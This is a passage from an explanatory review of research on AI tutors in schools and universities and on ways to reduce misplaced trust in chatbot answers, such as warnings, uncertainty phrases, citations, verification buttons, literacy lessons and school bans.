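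The advantage of Socratic tutoring is uncertain. It was barely statistically significant, and it did not extend to two other test questions that went beyond the practised skills. The tutoring also took 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the explanations, and the experiment doesn't show whether the other participants would have learned as much by spending the extra time on more practice problems. The test came immediately after practice, so it couldn't measure how long the benefit lasted. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the tutoring would not help, so they were at least not looking for this result.

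Another recent trial, by Walker and colleagues, had the opposite result. In it, 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5 on tasks about designing teaching materials. Students who immediately received the answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Hints may be more useful for an equation, which a learner can build up in small steps and check at each one, than for a principle that doesn't break down so neatly. But the two trials differed in too many other ways to confirm this.

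### AI tutors in schools

The strongest result for an AI tutor comes from Harvard, where undergraduates took two physics lessons in random order. One was with a tutor built for the course, and the other was a well-designed class where students actively solved problems. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, as measured by tests straight after the lessons.

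This is impressive because the alternative was good teaching, not a textbook or no help. But the students were at one of the world's most selective universities, and the tutor had safeguards against giving them solutions to practice problems. A teenager who asks a general chatbot for help at home has neither advantage.

Researchers usually report gains from longer trials in *standard deviations*, which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 would move an average pupil past about 4% of classmates, and a gain of 0.3 past about 12%. Human tutoring adds roughly 0.3. In eleven schools in Ghana, two sessions a week with Rori, a mathematics tutor that works through WhatsApp, produced a similar gain of about 0.36.

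*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a British trial of a tutor called Medly, found a similar gain of 0.33 in science among pupils preparing for GCSEs, the exams most English pupils take at 16. However, 31% of the 929 pupils who took the first test never took the second. More dropped out of the group without Medly, so the pupils remaining in the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

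Oreopoulos and Low ran a much longer trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy. It covered 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. Some pupils who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy during daily remedial sessions, while others had their usual remedial lessons. Pupils using Khan Academy could open Khanmigo with one click, and it was set up to guide them without giving answers.

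The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what Khan Academy achieves without AI. Nearly all the pupils tried the tutor, Khanmigo, but a typical pupil asked it for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages pupils sent, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial is good evidence that offering pupils a tutor doesn't get them to use it often. Because they used it so little, the trial is weak evidence about how well Khanmigo teaches those who talk to it.

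In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, focuses on a higher figure, the estimated gain of 0.14 from a full year of active participation. This better reflects what the programme can do for pupils who stay in it, but it still combines the effects of the tutor and the extra practice. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way." Pupils in another AI tutoring programme averaged two to five minutes a week, although their schools expected two half-hour sessions, according to LA School Report.

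Requiring more of pupils may help them learn. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tutor with nearly 7,000 American middle-school pupils. Overall, the tutor slowed their practice without improving their results on a later test. The most encouraging results came when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, but the gain was only marginally significant and mostly on material they had practised.

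### Study modes

Chatbot companies have added some of these teaching methods to their general products. ChatGPT has Study Mode, which asks students Socratic questions and gives feedback, and Gemini has Guided Learning. A student who asks why ice floats might first have to say what they think happens to water as it freezes. These modes change how the chatbot responds, but they don't necessarily use a stronger model.

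In one trial that Walker and colleagues list, 90 tenth-grade students in Taiwan did inquiry activities in three groups. One group used Study Mode, one got feedback from classmates, and one had no extra help. The Study Mode group scored higher than both others on argumentation and critical thinking, and reported more confidence. Its students did not differ from the others in their measured ability to monitor and manage their own learning.

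The Guided Learning trial was larger and closer to ordinary schooling. For eight weeks, teachers in Sierra Leone used Guided Learning in half of their mathematics lessons with pupils in grades 7 and 8. The pupils worked in pairs towards goals the teacher had set, then discussed the work as a class. Among the 1,423 pupils, those with Guided Learning gained 0.26 standard deviations more than those in standard lessons. Pupils who were already better at mathematics gained the most, so the programme may have widened the gap between them and the rest.

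Neither trial compared a study mode with the same chatbot in its ordinary mode. The benefit in Sierra Leone may have come partly from the pair work and discussion. A German trial compared a standard chatbot with versions that added prompts about study strategies or the value of the subject, and its 241 pupils learned about equally well with each version. Study modes may work better than those prompts, but these trials do not measure how much study modes improve on ordinary chat.

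Students can also avoid the teaching by getting the chatbot to give them the answer. Khan Academy's developers report that whenever they stop Khanmigo from giving away answers, some pupils soon find new ways to get them, which undoes part of the improvement (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*). A pupil in a hurry can ask a general chatbot, which in its ordinary mode will answer directly.

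### Whether a stronger model would teach better

A tutor's teaching method matters little unless the tutor is right most of the time. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by less than 2% with no hints, and the gains from ChatGPT's hints and human hints did not differ significantly. The researchers expect this approach to work only in subjects where the model can answer test questions well.

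On that basis, a stronger model should help little with school arithmetic, where Claude's smallest model matched its largest, and much more with specialist facts, where the smallest did far worse.

None of the 28 new student studies in Stanford's update compared a weaker model with a stronger one. Khan Academy has made such comparisons in live use by randomly assigning conversations to different versions of Khanmigo. One of its main measures is whether pupils who have used the tutor answer the next question correctly without it. The results also allow a rough comparison between the effects of changing the model and changing the instructions.

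| Change to Khanmigo | Significant effects |
|---|---|
| Newer model (GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o) writes the replies | Gave away the answer 97% less often; pupils wrote more |
| Same newer model checks the mathematics | Next answer correct 3.4% more often; more active thinking |
| Smaller model (GPT-4.1 mini instead of GPT-4.1) sorts requests | More active thinking; faster replies |
| Tutor told how well pupils know earlier skills, and to review them | Next answer correct 2.7% more often |
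| Shorter guidance from the part that checks the mathematics | Gave away the answer 86% less often; less active thinking |

Using the newer model to write replies almost stopped Khanmigo from giving away answers, but Udeshi and colleagues report no significant improvement in how pupils did on the next question. Using the newer model to check the mathematics did help, by about as much as telling the tutor what pupils already knew. Both gains were small, with margins of error almost as large as the gains. For one task, a smaller model worked better than a larger one.

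A pupil's answer to the next question is also a limited measure of learning, because the question comes in the same session and tests the same skill. The researchers count the answer only if the pupil doesn't ask for more help, so a change that makes struggling pupils ask again could make the results look better by excluding them.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (Fan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 university studies and found a moderate overall benefit from AI, which was largest when students worked together. Results did not differ significantly between GPT-3.5 and the much stronger GPT-4. But the studies measured outcomes ranging from exam scores to motivation, and this variety could hide a real difference between the models. Both models are far weaker than those of late 2026.

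A stronger model can reduce learning for students who want to avoid the work, because it can do more of their homework correctly. But for students who try the problem first and ask about what they don't understand, it can correct more of their mistakes and cause fewer new ones. In subjects where the free model is already reliable, most students would probably learn more by changing how they use it than by paying for a better one.

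## What reduces misplaced trust

Several remedies make people follow fewer of a chatbot's wrong answers, but some also make people follow fewer of its right ones. A few have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones on one kind of question but not on another.

### Discernment and general suspicion

Suppose people follow 90% of a chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After its maker adds a warning, they follow 75% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. They accept fewer mistakes, but both figures fell by 15 points, so they have become more suspicious without getting better at recognising mistakes. If they had instead followed 88% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, they would have become more discerning.

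An experiment can tell these apart only if the chatbot gives both right and wrong answers. If every answer is wrong, any loss of trust looks like an improvement. The researchers have to decide at random who gets the remedy, then measure the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers each group follows. The gap between the two shares is a simple measure of discernment. In the example, it is 10 points both before and after the warning, while in the better case it grows to 38.

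The effect of suspicion also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong and people become 15 percentage points less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, they reject seven or eight more wrong answers and as many more right ones. If only five are wrong, the same drop leads them to reject about 14 more right answers and, on average, less than one more wrong answer. Researchers often make a chatbot wrong half the time so that they have enough mistakes to study, which makes suspicion look less harmful than it would be in ordinary use.

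Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, use a stricter measure. Their participants answer a question alone, see a chatbot's advice and then answer again. The researchers count only cases where the advice differed from the first answer, since people who already agreed with the chatbot had no decision to make. They then divide the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people can't tell good advice from bad. But the ratio can also rise because people have become more suspicious of all advice. If the rate for good advice drops from 60% to 20% and the rate for bad advice drops from 50% to 10%, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 2, although the gap is still 10 points. It is therefore safer to look at both rates.

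### Warnings

The easiest remedy is a reminder that the chatbot can make mistakes, meant to prompt people to check. In spring 2024, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested this with 199 students taking a database course at a Canadian university (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*). The students answered a question alone and then revised their answer with a tutor based on GPT-4. For some randomly chosen students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to verify the information.

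Students could tick several options on this question, including "None of these", and the tutor's answers were sometimes misleading when they asked whether a particular option was correct. Students who saw no reminders lost an average of 0.14 marks out of 1 when they revised their answers, while those who saw reminders lost 0.05. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Across the whole class, students became more confident as their marks fell.

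Since the tutor's advice did more harm than good, a student who distrusted everything it wrote would also have lost fewer marks. The classroom result is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show whether students could tell good advice from bad or were just more suspicious of all of it.

An experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 online participants both good and bad advice, so it could test whether a remedy helped them tell the two apart. Participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in a jar from photographs. On the logic questions, a reminder to check the advice made people follow more of the good advice and less of the bad, which neither of the other two remedies achieved. The reminder did not improve discernment on the jars. It may help only when checking is possible, since people can reread an argument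 to look for a flaw but can't count beans hidden behind other beans.

Even on the logic questions, the reminder did not significantly raise the share of correct final answers. Across all groups, participants got 36% right alone and 46% after seeing the chatbot's advice. They would have got 62% right if they had picked the correct answer whenever either they or the chatbot had it.

A typical participant finished in under ten minutes, and people who see the same reminder every day may stop reading it. Warnings can also have unexpected effects. *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports a classroom experiment with 252 school students. Those who read that the tutor might make mistakes asked it for more hints, even though it worked the same way for everyone. They may have wanted more material to compare, or become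 less sure of their own work.

### Chatbots that say how sure they are

A standard warning is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so it can't show people which answers to check. A chatbot could do this by expressing doubt about some answers and not others.

Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right. In the earlier example, checking was worth the time only if more than 12.5% of answers were wrong, so checking all of this chatbot's answers would not be worthwhile. Now suppose it expresses doubt about 6 of its 10 wrong answers and 9 of its 90 right ones. Of those 15 answers, 40% are wrong, so they are worth checking. Fewer than 5% of the other 85 are wrong. By checking only the 15, the user could catch 6 of the 10 mistakes. If the chatbot expressed doubt about all 100 answers, that would not help the user choose which ones to check.

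In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. One group, for whom half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw the same answers without such phrases. Impersonal wording, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

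The researchers attached the phrases expressing doubt to right and wrong answers alike, so the phrases gave no clue to which answers were wrong. Even so, they seem to have made people more discerning. Within the group that saw "I'm not sure", expressed doubt raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the search engine was wrong, and lowered it only from 92.2% to 89.2% when the search engine was right.

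Doubt probably led people to look elsewhere. They reported using their own internet search for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others, and the search could give them information that the phrase did not. The phrase would therefore probably help less in an exam room, or on a question that a search cannot settle.

People who saw "I'm not sure" were less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5) than those who saw no doubt (3.25), so a company whose chatbot admits uncertainty more often than its rivals' may lose users. Participants without any AI answered 74.2% correctly, slightly more than the best group with it, although a more accurate AI search engine would have compared better.

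Showing uncertainty through numbers and colours has been less successful than expressing it in words. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed 192 people GPT-4o mini's answers to hard medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, a second saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw shading on the words with the highest uncertainty, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

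| What people saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Shading on uncertain words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

None of the displays widened the gap by more than a fraction of a point, and the differences between the gaps could be due to chance. The shading was meant to encourage caution, but it made people agree with the model more often overall.

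The scores for each step also discouraged checking, unlike "I'm not sure", which sent people to outside sources. People who saw the scores opened a link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and they ran fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough that people felt they could judge the answer from it. But the scores came from the model that wrote the answer, and models are often confident when they are wrong.

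Highlighting has worked better in at least one setting. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) found that colour-coded highlighting helped users of an AI search tool notice errors and make better decisions, with no effect on other outcomes. In the LSAT experiment, highlighting made people reject more bad advice, but they may have rejected more good advice too. The search tasks involved researching products to buy, where a shopper can look up a highlighted figure, whereas a highlighted word in a logical argument doesn't show what is wrong with the reasoning.

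*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which accurate confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions. If ten answers each have a score of 80% and two are wrong, the score doesn't show which two.

### Sources and checking tools

People can open a link to a source and compare it with the chatbot's answer, but the link's presence can also reassure them that the answer has some basis, even when the link is worthless. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, participants saw chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports that links also raised trust, even when they were incorrect or invented, in an experiment with a sample designed to represent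 the US population.

Participants who opened the cited links trusted the answers less than those who didn't, although this may be partly because people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

Many people don't check the sources linked in an answer. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people clicked on a link for about a third of the answers but said they had used the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some seem to have read only the titles, and one participant assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

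*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used a browser extension to record which pages its 199 participants visited. They answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant diversity after Brazil. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, and a button beside it opened a Google search. 82 participants looked at a web page or another non-AI source for every question, and 63 never did. Only about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened came from the chatbot's links.

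People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. Checking was mostly a personal habit, more common among people who trusted chatbots less. People who opened more non-AI pages did not get more answers right. The study used questions on which websites conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results, so a search could easily turn up the same mistake. Searching would probably help more with well-documented facts.

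Verifiable sources can help people judge which answers to rely on. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing scholarly answers to their evidence, cites research in which such sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones.

In the small study by Łajewska and Balog, truthful notes about sources and gaps also helped people choose the better of two answers. The notes moved people from the worse answer to the better one in 69 of 300 comparisons, and notes that tied individual statements to sources produced the most changes (27). General suspicion is a poor explanation, because a reader who distrusts both answers equally has no reason to switch. However, the researchers had built the worse answers themselves, so they knew what was missing. A chatbot would have to detect that its own answer lacked support before it could add such a note.

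A company could also build checking into the conversation. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this on 477 people, who believed they were trying out a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got false information in reply. One reply stated that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant's style was either very conversational or less so. In addition, participants saw one of four things:

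- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that it might be incorrect
- a button they had to click to check whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which they could ignore

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the chatty style, which they say makes people less likely to think of machines as mechanical and unable to make human judgements. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Nearly half of the people who could click it did.

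Every answer in the experiment was false, so it can't show whether the buttons helped people tell true answers from false ones. In principle they should, since a good checking tool would confirm true answers as well as expose false ones. A further experiment could test this by including true answers and measuring whether people still trusted them. The effect of the optional button is also uncertain, because the people who clicked it may have been more sceptical to begin with. A real tool would also sometimes fail to find the evidence, or find a website that repeats the mistake.

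Making chatbots less friendly would be simpler, but it would probably make people less likely to agree with right answers as well as wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a warm chatbot that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. Its estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, though less certain.

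### Two redesigned tutors

After most learners failed to report the errors planted in a statistics tutor, Li and colleagues tested two modified versions, one that gave shorter replies and one that always expressed uncertainty. They presented the work at a conference on human-computer interaction in April 2026.

Shorter replies were meant to reduce how much learners had to take in at once. They helped learners notice errors in logic, perhaps because contradictory statements are easier to spot when they are closer together. A false statement that contradicts nothing else in the reply is just as hard to recognise in a short answer. The shorter replies also did not lead learners to consult other resources more, and a beginner may need some of the explanation that the tutor leaves out.

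The tutor that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Learners seem to have become suspicious of the tutor in general. It expressed as much doubt about its good explanations as about its bad ones, so they could protect themselves only by relying less on all of them. A learner who ignores a false explanation and then gives up on the topic avoids a misconception but doesn't learn the statistics. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the expressions of uncertainty more credible and to keep learners working on the material when they stop using the chatbot.

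Bo, Wan and Anderson also tried a design in which the chatbot argued for an answer without stating it. Like the hints in study modes, this makes people do some thinking before they can take the advice. Participants rejected more bad advice on both the logic questions and the jars, but they took significantly longer and, by one measure, ignored more good advice about the jars. The extra time may be worthwhile for a student, but it would annoy someone who only wants to know when the next train leaves.

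### Teaching people to check

Lessons could teach people to check any chatbot's answers. Mary McVee, who studies literacy education at the University at Buffalo, recommends opening the links a chatbot provides and checking whether they support its answer. If there are no links, she suggests asking the chatbot for its sources and then finding the originals, according to *What students should check before trusting an AI answer* (2026).

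Few people seem to challenge a chatbot or ask it for evidence without being asked to. In a study summarised in Technion's *Who says that's true?*, all the participants talked with a chatbot, but almost no one did either. Many settled for the name of a familiar website.

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues gives some reason to think that knowledge about chatbots helps people avoid misplaced trust. Participants rated how well they understood seven terms related to AI and chatbots. When the chatbot was wrong, a participant whose rating was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of choosing the correct answer. When the chatbot was right, the rating made no clear difference. We would expect this pattern if participants with higher ratings were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

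People who trusted chatbots less, by contrast, did better when the chatbot was wrong but worse when it was right. Teaching students how chatbots fail could therefore be more useful than only telling them to be careful. But these findings are correlations, and the people who understood the terms may have differed in other ways, such as education. The findings don't show that a course would give someone else the same advantage.

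Teaching students to check claims can also backfire. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which people searched online to evaluate false or misleading news articles. Searching made them 18 to 22% more likely to rate the articles as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable results. Students therefore need to learn which sources to trust, and a teacher who only tells them to "look it up" may make them more likely to believe false claims.

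In a fair trial, researchers would randomly choose some classes to receive the lessons. Some weeks later, all the students would get a mix of right and wrong chatbot answers without knowing that anyone was testing their scepticism. The test would need right answers because students who had learned to reject everything would do well on one that contained only mistakes. The lessons would have worked if the trained students rejected more wrong answers and still accepted the right ones.

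The lessons could also include outcome feedback, which has helped people tell a reliable adviser from an unreliable one. A history teacher might have pupils question a chatbot about a period they have just studied and then reveal which answers were wrong. The main drawback is the class time this takes. Pupils would still need to know something about each new subject to check answers about it.

### Telling people which model they have

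A label could help people judge a model as a whole, while links and expressions of doubt concern individual answers. Judging the model is hard now because free users see little about which one is answering. In the earlier example, a label that got users of the weak model to start checking every answer would save them an hour per 100 questions. A notice when a fallback model takes over could have the same effect partway through a conversation.

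A name such as "Luna" would not be enough to prevent misplaced trust, because most people don't know how often Luna is wrong. In the Canadian classroom, 33 students compared the tutor with ChatGPT, and most preferred ChatGPT. One wrote that the tutor "seemed like gpt 1 in comparison", although the tutor ran on GPT-4. Students asked Bo, Kumar and colleagues for statistics on the tutor's accuracy and a confidence figure for each answer.

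A single accuracy figure could also mislead people, because a small model's accuracy varies widely between subjects. An accurate label would have to distinguish between them. If the difference in accuracy between models is as small as it was between Luna and Sol on OpenAI's factual prompts, a prominent warning on the free model could make people reject good answers for little benefit.

The classroom experiment tested another kind of disclosure by having some students read the hidden instructions that controlled the tutor before they used it. Their marks did not differ significantly from those of students who read an unrelated text, but their confidence rose less. Information about a system can therefore affect how sure people feel, though these instructions didn't include the tutor's error rate.

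None of the experiments in this section tested how a model label or a fallback notice affects trust. To test this, researchers could randomly give people a weak or a strong model and tell half of each group which one they had. A good label would make people with the weak model check its answers more often, without making people with the strong model reject correct answers.

A university or government could also pay for students to use a stronger model. This would bring the quality of the answers closer to the trust students already have in them, though it would not make students better at judging which answers to trust. In the same example, moving someone who never checks from the weak model to the strong one would save two and a half hours per 100 questions. The benefit would be small in subjects where the free model is already reliable. Students who later lost access might also go back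 to a free model and still not check its answers.

The official approval that comes with such a scheme could itself raise trust. Many students in the Canadian class trusted the tutor because their instructor had approved it. One called it merely "ok" but would use it mainly because of that approval. Another wanted the tutor to be responsible for any mistakes in its information. A university that endorses a chatbot may therefore lead students to believe more of the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. The experiments described here did not measure this effect.

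### Keeping chatbots out of schools

For the 2026–27 school year, New York City imposed a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students through eighth grade (usually age 13 or 14 at the end of the year). High-school students get lessons in AI literacy and may use the tools in limited, guided ways. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

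The case for restriction is strongest for beginners, who are the least able to recognise a wrong explanation. Warnings and links help them little if they can't check what they read. For the same reason, Li suggested that teachers consider introducing chatbots only after students have learned the basics of a topic. Restriction also keeps students working things out for themselves, which matters even when the chatbot is right. McVee points to a working paper on more than 26,000 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 who were followed for 30 months. Those who adopted AI finished their homework faster and got better marks for it, but their exam results declined. These students may have differed from the rest in other ways, and most were older than the pupils covered by New York's moratorium.

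One objection to school bans, McVee notes, is that students find ways to use the technology anyway. A school can control its computers and lessons, but a pupil with a phone can still ask a free chatbot for help at home, where no teacher will notice a mistake. McVee also argues that children's needs change as they develop, so it is hard to give every grade the same rules. In her view, whether a tool helps depends partly on how the teacher introduces it and what the assignment is meant to teach.

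Where a chatbot ban works, it keeps pupils from following right answers as well as wrong ones. It gives them no practice in telling the two apart, so they may be just as trusting when it ends. New York's rules partly address this by adding lessons in high school, but a pupil who starts using chatbots at home at 11 will have had several years to form habits before those lessons begin.
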